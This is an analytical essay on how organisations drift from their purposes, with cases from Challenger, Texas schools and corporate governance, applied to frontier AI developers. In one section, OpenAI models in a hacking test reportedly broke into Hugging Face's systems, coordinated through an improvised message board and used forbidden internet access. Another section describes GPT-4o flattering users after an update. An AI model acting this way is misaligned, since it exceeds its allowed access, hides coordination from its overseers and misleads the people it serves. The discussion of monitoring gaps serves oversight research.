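On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, with the second as a backup. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work.

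NASA's purpose was not vague on this point, since everyone involved wanted the crew to come home. Yet engineers had known about trouble with the joint for years:

- **1977:** Tests showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of tightening. Engineers adjusted the design and accepted it.
- **November 1981:** On the shuttle's second flight, hot gas eroded one of the first-line rings. Laboratory tests suggested that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, so engineers treated the damage as within a safe margin.
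- **December 1982:** NASA reclassified the joint as one without a dependable backup, because the second ring might not seal in all conditions. It then waived its own requirement for a backup, and flights went on.
- **January 1985:** After unusually cold nights, gas blew past a first-line ring and left soot behind it. Engineers began to suspect that cold made the rubber too stiff to seal.
- **July 1985:** After finding worse damage in a similar joint, Marshall imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each flight. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a catastrophe could follow.
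- **27 January 1986:** With freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous case. Marshall's managers challenged their data, which also included a gas leak on a warm day. Thiokol asked for a break, and four of its senior managers reversed the advice without giving the engineers a vote.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to a schedule. Engineers and managers repeatedly acknowledged a sign of danger formally, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk, and flew the shuttle. They treated each safe return as evidence that they could accept slightly more damage the next time. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that a group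 comes to accept what its own original standards would have ruled out.

She also described structural secrecy, in which an organisation's ordinary structure conceals information although nobody is trying to conceal it. NASA reviewed each launch at several levels, and each level passed a summary to the one above, so a long argument about the rubber seals could reach the top as one line about an accepted risk. On the night before the launch, Marshall's managers regarded the dispute with Thiokol as settled at their own level, and the senior officials who gave final approval never heard that the engineers had objected. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, found a similar gap in estimates of the danger. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman remarked that at the managers'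 rate, NASA could launch every day for about 300 years and expect to lose one shuttle.

Vaughan's reading has had serious critics. A committee of the House of Representatives had already blamed the accident on years of bad technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, who had enough information to act, and rejected poor communication as the root cause. Charles Perrow, who had distinguished official from operative goals, objected that Vaughan used culture to explain what was really an exercise of power. In his view, managers under pressure to launch overrode people with less authority. Evidence from the night before the launch supports him. One Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly testified that the engineers, who normally had to show that a launch was safe, now had to prove that it wasn't.

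These accounts conflict less when applied to particular people at particular times. Between 1981 and 1985, most of the people who accepted the damaged rings seem to have believed that the joint was safe enough, and Vaughan explains well how they came to believe it. The top officials were also ignorant, at least of the engineers' objection. But Thiokol's managers had heard that objection from their own staff a few minutes before they overrode it. They may have persuaded themselves that the evidence was weak, but if they did not, they deviated knowingly.

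### What OpenAI's staff noticed, and when

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability inside what it believed was an isolated environment. Nobody had told the models to attack another company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, contains the fullest record of who noticed what.

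| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team saw an agent, a model working on its own, using an improvised message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| **27 June** | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
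| **5 July** | After an internal service failed, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, fixed known weaknesses and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| **11–13 July** | Hugging Face's own staff detected an intrusion | Hugging Face reported it to the police and made it public on 16 July |
| **17 July** | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's announcement | It got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
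| **19–20 July** | A new alert led OpenAI's responders to their own models | They told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face went to law enforcement without knowing whose system it was. OpenAI therefore saw the attack as another company's emergency for several days before it discovered that its own models had caused it.

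OpenAI's explanation describes something like structural secrecy. OpenAI wrote that on 5 July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", although a team had seen agents using one in May. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that rebuilding the failed service also wiped the board, so the most visible sign of the problem disappeared while the models' tendency to behave this way remained.

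How OpenAI classified the problem also mattered. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI wrote that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A security specialist faced with a compromised server will look for the vulnerability and fix it, while a researcher who studies models' behaviour is more likely to ask why agents that were meant to work separately had started to cooperate. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding, leaving research tests largely uncovered. It estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

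Not For Private Gain is more critical, arguing that the details OpenAI released strongly suggest the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. It quotes an employee's remark that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and says nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier failures. OpenAI announced in July that it was regularly briefing the committee, but that announcement concerned the controls it imposed afterwards.

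Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, interprets the record as showing that the team decided in late May not to interfere, halt work or pass the news upwards. That goes further than OpenAI's wording. Leaders may instead have been unaware because the team told someone else or reported the episode as a minor oddity. The decision of 27 June is clearer, since OpenAI records that on-call staff saw what the agents were doing and advised against stopping. Outside investigators could have resolved some of this, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the two independent research groups it brought in, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. By then staff had been seeing signs of trouble for six weeks.

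The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes two employees who warned top executives months before the accident. The executives replied that tests had to move as fast as possible so that models could come out on time. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reported that some staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

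These warnings were about the company's general security, not the message board. An executive could have known since spring that security was weak and still have known nothing about what the agents were doing in June. On the evidence so far, the leaders who handled the July response were ignorant of the specific danger. If the *Times* is right, executives had at least heard about the general weakness, though it is uncertain whether they believed it. OpenAI's behaviour afterwards fits ignorance fairly well, because its corrections were expensive. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company paused some work on models and delayed the release of its next one. But Alabama's attorney general had also sent it a subpoena by then, so its continued caution may have had motives other than regret.

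### Work handed on until nobody holds the purpose

At OpenAI, somebody knew about the message board, but the information did not reach others. An organisation can also reach a point where no one has the relevant knowledge, because each person was told what to do but not why.

*Lost Purposes*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, begins with how easily individuals keep track of what their actions are for. To get chocolate, someone finds their keys, opens the car door and drives to the supermarket. If the shop has no chocolate, they don't keep opening the car door, because one mind holds the whole plan and drops a step once it has no purpose. In a large organisation, the person whose job is to open the car door may never learn whether the shop had any chocolate.

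Yudkowsky argues that information and incentive are both lost at every link between an action and its result. When incentive is lost, people drift towards the wrong ends, because they work for whatever pays them. When information is lost, they become ignorant. He gives the example of a swordfighter who has learned parries from a teacher without understanding what each one is for, and so cannot tell when a rule has an exception. His main case is American schooling, where politicians, officials, publishers and textbook committees stand between the taxpayer and the child, and the committee that buys books for one year group does not coordinate with the committee for the next.

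Small losses add up quickly over a series of handovers. If each handover has a 10 per cent chance of losing the reason for a task, and the losses are independent, the reason survives six handovers with a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Real losses are rarely independent, because the quality of one written brief can affect every later handover. People can also recover a lost reason by going back and asking.

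The essay argues from examples, some of them half remembered, and proves less than its tone suggests. Division of labour works because most people can do their jobs without holding the whole purpose in mind. A technician who calibrates laboratory scales does not need a theory of public health. But an organisation does need somebody who knows why each task exists and has the authority to stop it. Chin and colleagues similarly require anyone in control to keep resetting goals as well as setting them. They count the inability to change goals as a way of losing control, even when the machinery for pursuing them works.

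AI developers are now lengthening the chain by handing research to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. The handoff has gone furthest in doing the work. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, and by August 2026 it led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that an agent completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised, corrected and approved its work.

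Review is moving the same way. Each week, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. The software flags one or two records in every thousand, so the weekly total is between 50 million and 100 million, and people read between one in a million and one in two million. This is less alarming if most of the work is routine and the software picks the right 50. But Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively tested the summarising and human review that follow the flags. If one incident produced 5,000 flags, people would need almost two years to read them at the present pace.

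Decision-making has shifted to AI agents less than any other part of the work. Senior people at the companies still set the general direction and approve releases. But in one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was to set the direction. Pistillo and colleagues warn that once agents choose research priorities, staff may lose sight of "which goals are being pursued in the first place and why".

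A company can stop knowing what its safety research is for even if every agent doing the research is obedient. Suppose a research director asks a group of agents to make the next model harder to misuse. The agents divide the request into forty questions, drop the ones that look unpromising and report good progress on the rest. A manager approves the results, which are sound. A year later, the director has left and the agents are extending the same work. The manager's successor can see that every experiment succeeded, but not which forms of misuse the agents set aside or whether anyone agreed to that.

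This is a forecast from an organisation that wants governments to demand more disclosure, and most of its figures come from what the companies chose to publish. Delegation to agents could also preserve reasons better than delegation to people. Agents can record why they took each step, and they don't change jobs and forget the brief, as people can. But the record helps only if someone reads it, and people at these companies are reading a shrinking share of these records.

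### Chosen ignorance

In all these cases, people would presumably have wanted to know. The sociologist Linsey McGoey has studied situations in which people have reasons not to. In a 2012 article, *The logic of strategic ignorance*, she argues that ignorance can help institutions command resources and deny liability after a disaster. Her main case is Ketek, an antibiotic that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed in 2004 and that doctors later linked to liver failure and deaths. In 2003 FDA officials had shown outside advisers a large safety study of the drug without telling them that the agency was already investigating the integrity of the study's data. McGoey found that when the affair became public, each party tried to show that it had known less than the others.

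A board may leave a question unasked because its directors have limited time, rather than to avoid the answer. If they tried to read every safety alert, they would not have time to understand them. Aristotle's rule about carelessness helps to separate innocent ignorance from culpable ignorance, but a careless board, unlike one that deviates knowingly, does not know that it is failing its purpose.

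American law has a more exact test for wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind, and so as culpable as someone who knows, if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The defendant had copied a rival's deep fryer. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but deliberately didn't mention the copying, and the lawyer found no problem.

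The same test applies to an organisation's ends. Ignorance becomes knowing deviation when the people in charge think their conduct probably departs from the end and deliberately avoid confirming it. An AI developer's leaders would be knowingly deviating if they cancelled a safety test because they expected it to show that a model was dangerous. Cancelling it because they sincerely thought it uninformative would not count, even if they were wrong.

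OpenAI's limits on the METR and Redwood inquiry look suspicious when compared with the deep fryer, but the company itself published the warning signs from May and June, which suggests it was not trying to avoid knowing about them. The executives' reported reply to the two employees is harder to excuse. If they thought the warnings were probably correct and went ahead without checking, they partly chose not to know what the agents were doing in June.

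Boards also have a duty to look for problems when they have no reason to suspect any. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria bacteria in ice cream from the American company Blue Bell killed three people. Managers had received positive tests for years, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) that shareholders could sue, because the facts they alleged supported the inference that the board had made no effort to set up a system for keeping itself informed about food safety, the central risk of its business. Under Delaware law, such a failure counts as bad faith. If an AI developer lets agents review one another's safety work but has no way for a serious finding to reach a human who can act on it, its directors would have trouble explaining why their case was different.

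## Wrong ends from within: when means and measures replace the purpose

A well-informed organisation can still pursue the wrong end. Any large purpose needs means, such as staff, money and rules, and usually some measure of progress. The people who manage these deal with them every day and see the purpose itself far less often. They can come to treat a means or a measure as the end, a process called goal displacement. Investor pressure can speed this up, but it also happens without outside pressure and among people acting in good faith.

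### Parties, rules and rewards

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels asked why socialist parties, which preached equality, ended up in the hands of a few leaders. His main case was Germany's Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged. The party wanted to replace capitalism, and for that it needed millions of votes. Winning them took newspapers, offices, funds and full-time officials. Many officials were former workers who could not easily go back to the factory, so their living depended on the party's survival. A general strike might have advanced socialism, but it might also have led the government to suppress the party's organisation, as it had between 1878 and 1890. Officials therefore advised caution, and they could do so sincerely because they believed that whatever protected the party protected socialism. Michels concluded that "from a means, organization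 becomes an end".

Michels thought this happened in every large organisation and called it the iron law of oligarchy, but there are exceptions. In 1956 Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an American printers' union with two internal parties, whose members regularly voted the ruling party out of office. Its leaders earned little more than working printers and could return to the trade, so losing office did not ruin them. The union is a counterexample to Michels's law but fits his explanation for it, since officials have less reason to protect an organisation above all else if they can afford to leave it.

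Robert Merton found the same process in the way officials treat rules. An office needs clerks who apply its rules reliably, so it trains them to respect the rules and promotes those who do. Eventually they value the rules for their own sake and apply them even in cases nobody foresaw. Merton's example, in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because his time in Antarctica with Byrd's expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence they required.

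Organisations can also reward people for pursuing the wrong end. Steven Kerr's 1975 essay on rewarding one thing while hoping for another gives the example of orphanages. Their purpose is to place children in good homes, but a director's budget, staff and prestige often depended on how many children lived in the orphanage. It was therefore rational for directors to make adoption difficult. Kerr blamed such rewards partly on managers' fascination with objective criteria, which leads them to reward whatever they can count. He also listed hypocrisy as a cause, because some managers knowingly deviate from the stated end, getting the behaviour they want while claiming to hope for something better.

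A single scheme can involve both failures, with senior managers pursuing a wrong end while people below them know that something is amiss and carry on. In *Study sheds light on how, why middle managers can coerce employees* (University of Kansas, 2017), the management researcher Niki den Nieuwenboer describes a company whose senior managers were so intent on a unit's performance numbers that these replaced the goal. Middle managers then pressed their subordinates into producing the "right" figures unethically. Many employees objected, but most went along, if only to keep their jobs. Senior managers never checked whether anyone was doing the work that the figures stood for.

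### How much of a good score is real

Even when nobody cheats, a high score usually overstates the achievement behind it. Suppose an AI developer trains many versions of a model and wants to release the most helpful one. It cannot observe helpfulness directly, so it uses a test. Each version's score x is its true value v plus an error e:

x = v + e

Assume that value and error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, around zero, so that zero stands for an average version. The expected true value of a version with score x is then

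E[v | x] = x · σ²(v) / (σ²(v) + σ²(e))

where σ² is the variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between versions.

The formula is easiest to understand when the two variances are equal. Value and error then have identical distributions, so on average each contributes half of a score's difference from the average. A version that scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average, with the other 5 points due to luck. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, only a quarter of the apparent gain is real.

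Testing more versions widens the gap between the best version's score and its true value. With both variances equal to 1, the best-scoring version out of 100 will on average score about 3.5 and have a true value of about 1.8. The best-scoring version out of 10,000 will on average score about 5.4 and have a true value of about 2.7. The developer has found a better model, but the score now overstates the model's true value by about 2.7 points instead of 1.8.

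In this model, a higher score is always evidence of a higher true value, even if it exaggerates that value. This depends on the model's assumptions. If errors are occasionally enormous, the highest scores may consist almost entirely of error. And if people can raise the score without raising the true value, the error is no longer random. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, covers this situation. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

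### Effort moves to what managers can measure

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how even an accurate measure can do harm. In their model, an employer wants an employee to do several tasks but can measure some of them much better than others. The employee's attention is limited, so putting more effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into another. A bonus for the measured task then draws effort away from the rest. If the loss is large enough, the employer does best to pay a flat salary with no bonus, even though it could measure and reward part of the job.

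Take an engineer at an AI developer who works 40 hours a week. The engineer can spend the time raising a model's score on a public test, which a manager can measure, or looking for unexpected dangers, which the manager can't. Suppose that the first hour on either task brings about 40 points of satisfaction and each further hour brings one point less. Without a bonus, the engineer spends 20 hours on each. Now the manager adds a bonus worth b points for each hour of progress on the test score. The engineer shifts time until another hour on either task is equally attractive:

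40 − t₁ + b = 40 − t₂, with t₁ + t₂ = 40

Here t₁ is the time spent on the test score and t₂ is the time spent looking for dangers. Solving for t₁ gives 20 + b/2. Suppose the company needs both kinds of work, so the week's value to the company is t₁ × t₂.

| Bonus per hour (b) | Hours on the test score | Hours looking for dangers | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20 | 20 | 400 |
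| **20** | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| **40** | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The manager sees measured output double, while the value of the work falls to nothing.

The size of the loss depends on how the two tasks combine to produce value for the company. If an hour on either task were always worth the same, the bonus would only waste money. The example also assumes that the engineer will look for dangers without extra pay, just as Holmström and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus. Where people don't, a flat salary is a poor remedy.

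They also suggest giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. AI developers do some of this when they set up separate safety teams. But somebody still has to divide money and computing power between the teams, and that person faces the same choice as the engineer, on a larger scale.

### Exemptions in Texas schools

Texas tried something like this experiment on its schools. In 1993 the state began to sort them into four rating categories, mainly by the share of pupils who passed its tests in reading, writing and mathematics, and it published the ratings. A high rating could bring money and freedom from some regulations, while the lowest exposed a school to sanctions. From 1994 a school had to meet the required pass rate for all its pupils together and for its white, Hispanic, black and poor pupils separately. Some pupils did not count towards these rates, including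 those in special education, those who took the test in Spanish and those who were absent on the day.

Schools could raise their pass rates without teaching pupils anything more, by exempting those who would fail. If 70 out of 100 pupils would pass, exempting ten of the others raises the pass rate from 70 per cent to 78 per cent (70 out of 90).

Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal Displacement*, treated unusually liberal exemptions as a form of organisational cheating and examined which school districts used them. They found that cheating was associated with scarce resources and extreme task demands. This makes sense if people are most tempted to manipulate a number where honest improvement is hardest. The association is hard to interpret, though, because a poor district with many struggling pupils may also have more pupils with a genuine claim to exemption.

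A later study, Cullen and Reback's *Tinkering Toward Accolades* (2006), reduced this problem by comparing groups of pupils within the same school. They reasoned that a school gains most by exempting pupils from whichever group is holding its rating down. If schools were acting strategically, exemptions should rise most in that group, and they did. In years when black pupils were doing worse than others at their school, the school's exemption rate for them was inflated by up to 14 per cent. For Hispanic pupils the figure was up to 7 per cent. The state had set separate requirements for each group so that schools would try to help them all, but this gave schools a reason to exempt pupils from the groups that most needed help.

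Cullen and Reback describe the gaming as moderate, and it can explain at most part of the state's apparent progress. Between 1994 and 1998, the average pass rate in mathematics rose from 41 to 73 per cent for black pupils and from 71 to 90 per cent for white pupils. The overall exemption rate fell after 1995.

Researchers disagreed about how much pupils had learned. Haney, in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, pointed out that passes on the state's exit tests rose by 20 per cent between 1994 and 1997, while the pass rate on a college-readiness test fell from 65.2 to 43.3 per cent. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, also doubted the gains, which were much larger than Texan pupils' gains on a national test that put no comparable pressure on schools. Toenjes and Dworkin (2002), in *Are Increasing Test Scores in Texas Really a Myth*,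 defended the gains against Haney's criticism.

The exemptions show that schools responded to the measure, but not what their staff believed. A head teacher who exempted a capable pupil to lift a rating, and knew that this did the pupil no good, deviated knowingly. Another might have exempted such a pupil after coming to think that a high rating was what made a good school, and the statistics would have been the same.

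### The flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model that most of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users were talking to. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled people's anger and urged impulsive actions.

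OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and a scoring system rates them on signals such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

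Some invented figures show how a change of weights can do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on approval. If approval counts for a tenth of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If approval counts for four tenths, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4. Each signal measures the same thing as before, and nobody has decided to reward flattery.

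The company then relied on users' approval again when it decided whether to release the update. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, but some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The company released the update based on the test and trial results, despite the testers' concerns. The trial could not expose the error in the training data, because users who liked flattery there would also like it in a trial.

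For a few days, OpenAI treated users' approval as if it settled what was good for them, even though its own experts had given it reason to doubt that. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, decided by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began to withdraw it on Monday. That is too short an episode to count as mission drift. OpenAI also called the release the wrong decision, whereas people who have fully adopted a substitute for their purpose tend to defend it.

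OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems of behaviour even when its metrics look good, which addresses the fault directly. It also promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but long-term satisfaction still measures approval, and some people are happy for years with an adviser who never contradicts them.

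### The argument for staying at the frontier

The most important means at an AI developer is its place at the frontier, the small group of companies with the most capable models. Some of these companies say that the technology could be catastrophic and build it anyway. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whatever one careful company decides.
2. How well this goes depends partly on how careful the leading developers are.
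3. A company has most influence over this if it is one of the leaders. It can study the most capable models, show rivals that safeguards are practical and get a hearing from governments.
4. Staying among the leaders costs a great deal, so the company has to sell products and raise money.
5. A company that cares about safety should therefore build and sell frontier models.

OpenAI argues in its Charter that to have influence it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy would not be enough. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic added that some of the most serious dangers might appear only in very capable systems, so researchers would struggle to study these dangers without access to such systems.

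In this argument, being at the frontier is valuable only for what it lets a company do, but it can become an end in itself in several ways. Staff and managers make their careers at a company that leads the field, much as Michels's officials made theirs in the party. The company's rank is public and changes with every new model, while nobody can measure how much more careful the company has made its rivals. By Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, effort will shift towards improving the rank. The claim that somebody will build the technology anyway also becomes truer each time a careful company acts on it.

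We can learn more about a company's purpose from how it uses a lead than from whether it wants one. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a reckless rival. It could spend four of those months testing its model and still release first, so the lead would have provided some safety. If it always uses the time to start on the next model, it may stay six months ahead for years without gaining the safety that was supposed to justify the race.

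Some evidence suggests that companies do use the time. According to Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays to models twice and had caused others by requesting more information. It's unclear how long these delays were or what prompted them. The developers can also point to their influence on one another. Within eight months of Anthropic's first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one. But the British government was asking companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic can't take all the credit.

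If the careful companies withdrew, the technology might arrive a little later and in worse hands, and someone who accepts that forecast can reasonably want them to stay at the frontier. But this argument includes no point at which a company should leave, so the company has to set one. Otherwise, it can use the same argument to justify building every new model.

Critics have only weak evidence from OpenAI's language that a means has replaced its purpose. Not For Private Gain criticizes the company for sometimes describing its mission as building artificial general intelligence (AGI), when the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. One of the campaign's sources is a job advertisement, which may only reflect a recruiter's shorthand. This complaint would be harder to make against Anthropic, whose charter makes developing advanced AI part of its purpose, though it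 does not require Anthropic to be among the leaders.

### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI once said when it would leave the race. Its Charter promises to stop competing with a careful, like-minded project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. The Charter leaves the details to individual agreements but suggests a typical trigger of a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise is a good test of whether OpenAI still treats being at the frontier as a means. If all that matters is that humanity benefits, the company should be willing to give up its place to a careful rival that is closer to the goal.

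To be ready to keep the promise, OpenAI would have to track rivals' progress, decide which of them qualify and find out whether competition law allows two leading developers to join forces. It would also need a plan for its staff, computers and customers, and its investors would need to know about it. Most of this would cost little compared with training a model. There is no public sign that OpenAI has done any of it. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that the company had given little indication of how it regarded the promise.

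OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an August 2026 interview cited by the campaign that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call artificial general intelligence by the end of the year. If he was right, a careful rival a year behind would also have had a good chance of success within two years. OpenAI could reply that the promise applies only to a project that gets close before OpenAI does. That is a fair reading of the text, but it means the promise has no effect while OpenAI believes it is ahead.

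Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had adopted new principles that leave the promise out. In June, OpenAI (2026) said that these principles, beginning with democratisation, guide its work. Altman may have given the reason on his blog, where he compared artificial general intelligence to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and argued for sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. On that view, helping the leading project to finish first could be a mistake, because it would concentrate power.

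Altman's worry could justify openly withdrawing the promise, which would be a legitimate revision. But as of September, OpenAI's website still carried the Charter with the promise in it, and the company's agreements with the two attorneys general require it to publish the Charter. OpenAI may have a confidential plan for keeping the promise, since talks with a rival would be sensitive. Its leaders may also have privately decided never to keep it, in which case they are deviating knowingly. If neither is true, they most likely believe the mission requires OpenAI to lead, and so have never asked when it should give up that lead.

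## Wrong ends from outside: investors, suppliers and staff

Frontier AI developers depend on investors for money and on a few very large technology companies for most of their computing power, and rivals are always trying to hire away their researchers. Investors, suppliers and researchers all have purposes of their own. A developer's leaders may come to serve those purposes while still believing that they are serving the company's stated end.

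### Resource dependence

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that whoever supplies what an organisation cannot do without gains influence over what it does. This is called resource dependence. A supplier has most influence when the organisation badly needs the resource, the supplier can decide who gets it, and few others offer it. A charity that gets half its income from one foundation has to consider what that foundation thinks of its programmes, but it would depend far less on any one donor if it raised the same sum from 10,000 people. An AI developer can easily replace its furniture supplier, but if it falls out with the company that runs its data centres, it may have nowhere to train its next model.

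Dependence on outsiders also changes who has power inside. Salancik and Pfeffer studied departments at the University of Illinois and found that the most powerful tended to be those that brought in the most outside grants and contracts. Powerful departments then did better when the university divided its general budget. In the hospitals Perrow studied, power likewise went to whichever group handled the most pressing task.

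Outside influence can lead an institution to deviate knowingly from its stated ends, as when a chief executive drops a required safety test to please an investor. Institutions usually adopt wrong ends more slowly. For example, an investor asks for a director with commercial experience, the director helps choose the next chief executive, and the chief executive hires managers who have run fast-growing companies. None of them has betrayed anything, but after a few years the people in charge may sincerely believe that the organisation exists to grow, because they were hired to make it grow.

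### Amoral drift

Investors can push a company away from a social purpose even when most of them share it. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, call this amoral drift. They were replying to the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that companies should make money and leave good works to individuals and governments. Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman about charity, since shareholders can give money away as easily as the company can. They disagree when the same activity produces both the profit and the harm, because shareholders may be unable to undo the harm at a reasonable price. If a company published the weights of a dangerous model, for example, shareholders could not recall them with any amount of money.

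Suppose that 1,000 people each own one share in a company. A buyer who wants to carry out a profitable plan that will do $50,000 of harm to outsiders offers them $10 a share above the market price. Each shareholder counts harm they cause at half its value, so causing all of it would bother them as much as losing $25,000.

Someone who owned all 1,000 shares would gain $10,000 by selling, which is less than $25,000, and would refuse. The owner of a single share is in a different position. Selling brings in $10 for certain, but it causes the harm only if that one sale gives the buyer control. If p is the chance of this, the shareholder sells when

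10 > 25,000 × p

which means whenever p is below 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

p depends on how likely the other shareholders are to sell. If the buyer needs a majority and each of the other 999 shareholders is as likely to sell as not, p is about 0.025, and this shareholder refuses. If each of the others is 55 per cent likely to sell, p falls to about 0.0002, and the shareholder accepts. Expecting the bid to succeed therefore gives shareholders a reason to sell, which makes success more likely.

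The pressure is even stronger in Hart and Zingales's model, where shareholders feel responsible for harm only in proportion to their stake. Someone who owns one share in 1,000 then feels responsible for $50 of harm, weighs it like a $25 loss, and sells whenever p is below 0.4. With 1,000 independent shareholders, p is always far below that threshold.

The buyer can also threaten that, once it gains control, it will force out anyone who has not sold and pay them a lower price. Holding out then costs money whether the bid succeeds or fails.

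A vote works differently because nobody collects the $10 premium unless the majority approves. A single vote therefore has the same small chance of causing the gain as of causing the harm.

| | Gain from saying yes | Weight of the harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sole owner** | $10,000 | $25,000 | Refuse |
| **Small shareholder, asked to sell** | $10 | $25,000 × p | Sell if p is below 0.0004 |
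| **Small shareholder, asked to vote** | $10 × p | $25,000 × p | Vote no, whatever p is |

In the last row, p cancels out, even if the harm counts for only $25. All 1,000 shareholders therefore vote against a plan that they might have allowed by selling one at a time.

American law has made this kind of takeover harder. Delaware's courts have made it difficult to pay late sellers much less than early ones. Many companies also have a "poison pill", which typically lets existing shareholders buy new shares at a discount if an unwelcome bidder acquires too many, so a bidder in effect has to win a vote first. Hart and Zingales think some amoral drift continues anyway, because directors and fund managers believe, mistakenly in their view, that they have a legal duty to maximise share value.

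Takeovers also push companies only toward higher profit. Hart and Zingales describe a company that makes $150 of profit and does $60 of damage, but could make $100 and do no damage. Someone who bought it to clean it up would pay $150 for a business that would then be worth $100.

This result assumes that buyers get no satisfaction from having cleaned up a company, but some rich people do. Investors also don't always press for profit. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales describe a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favor of changes that may lower a company's market value.

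Competition can strengthen or weaken the case for refusing a harmful method. If prices fall so far that the harmless method becomes unprofitable, the harmful method earns less too, so shareholders give up less by refusing it. But if a company has one unscrupulous rival, its refusal may only hand that rival the market. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway. AI developers face the same question when they justify staying at the frontier by saying that somebody will build the technology regardless.

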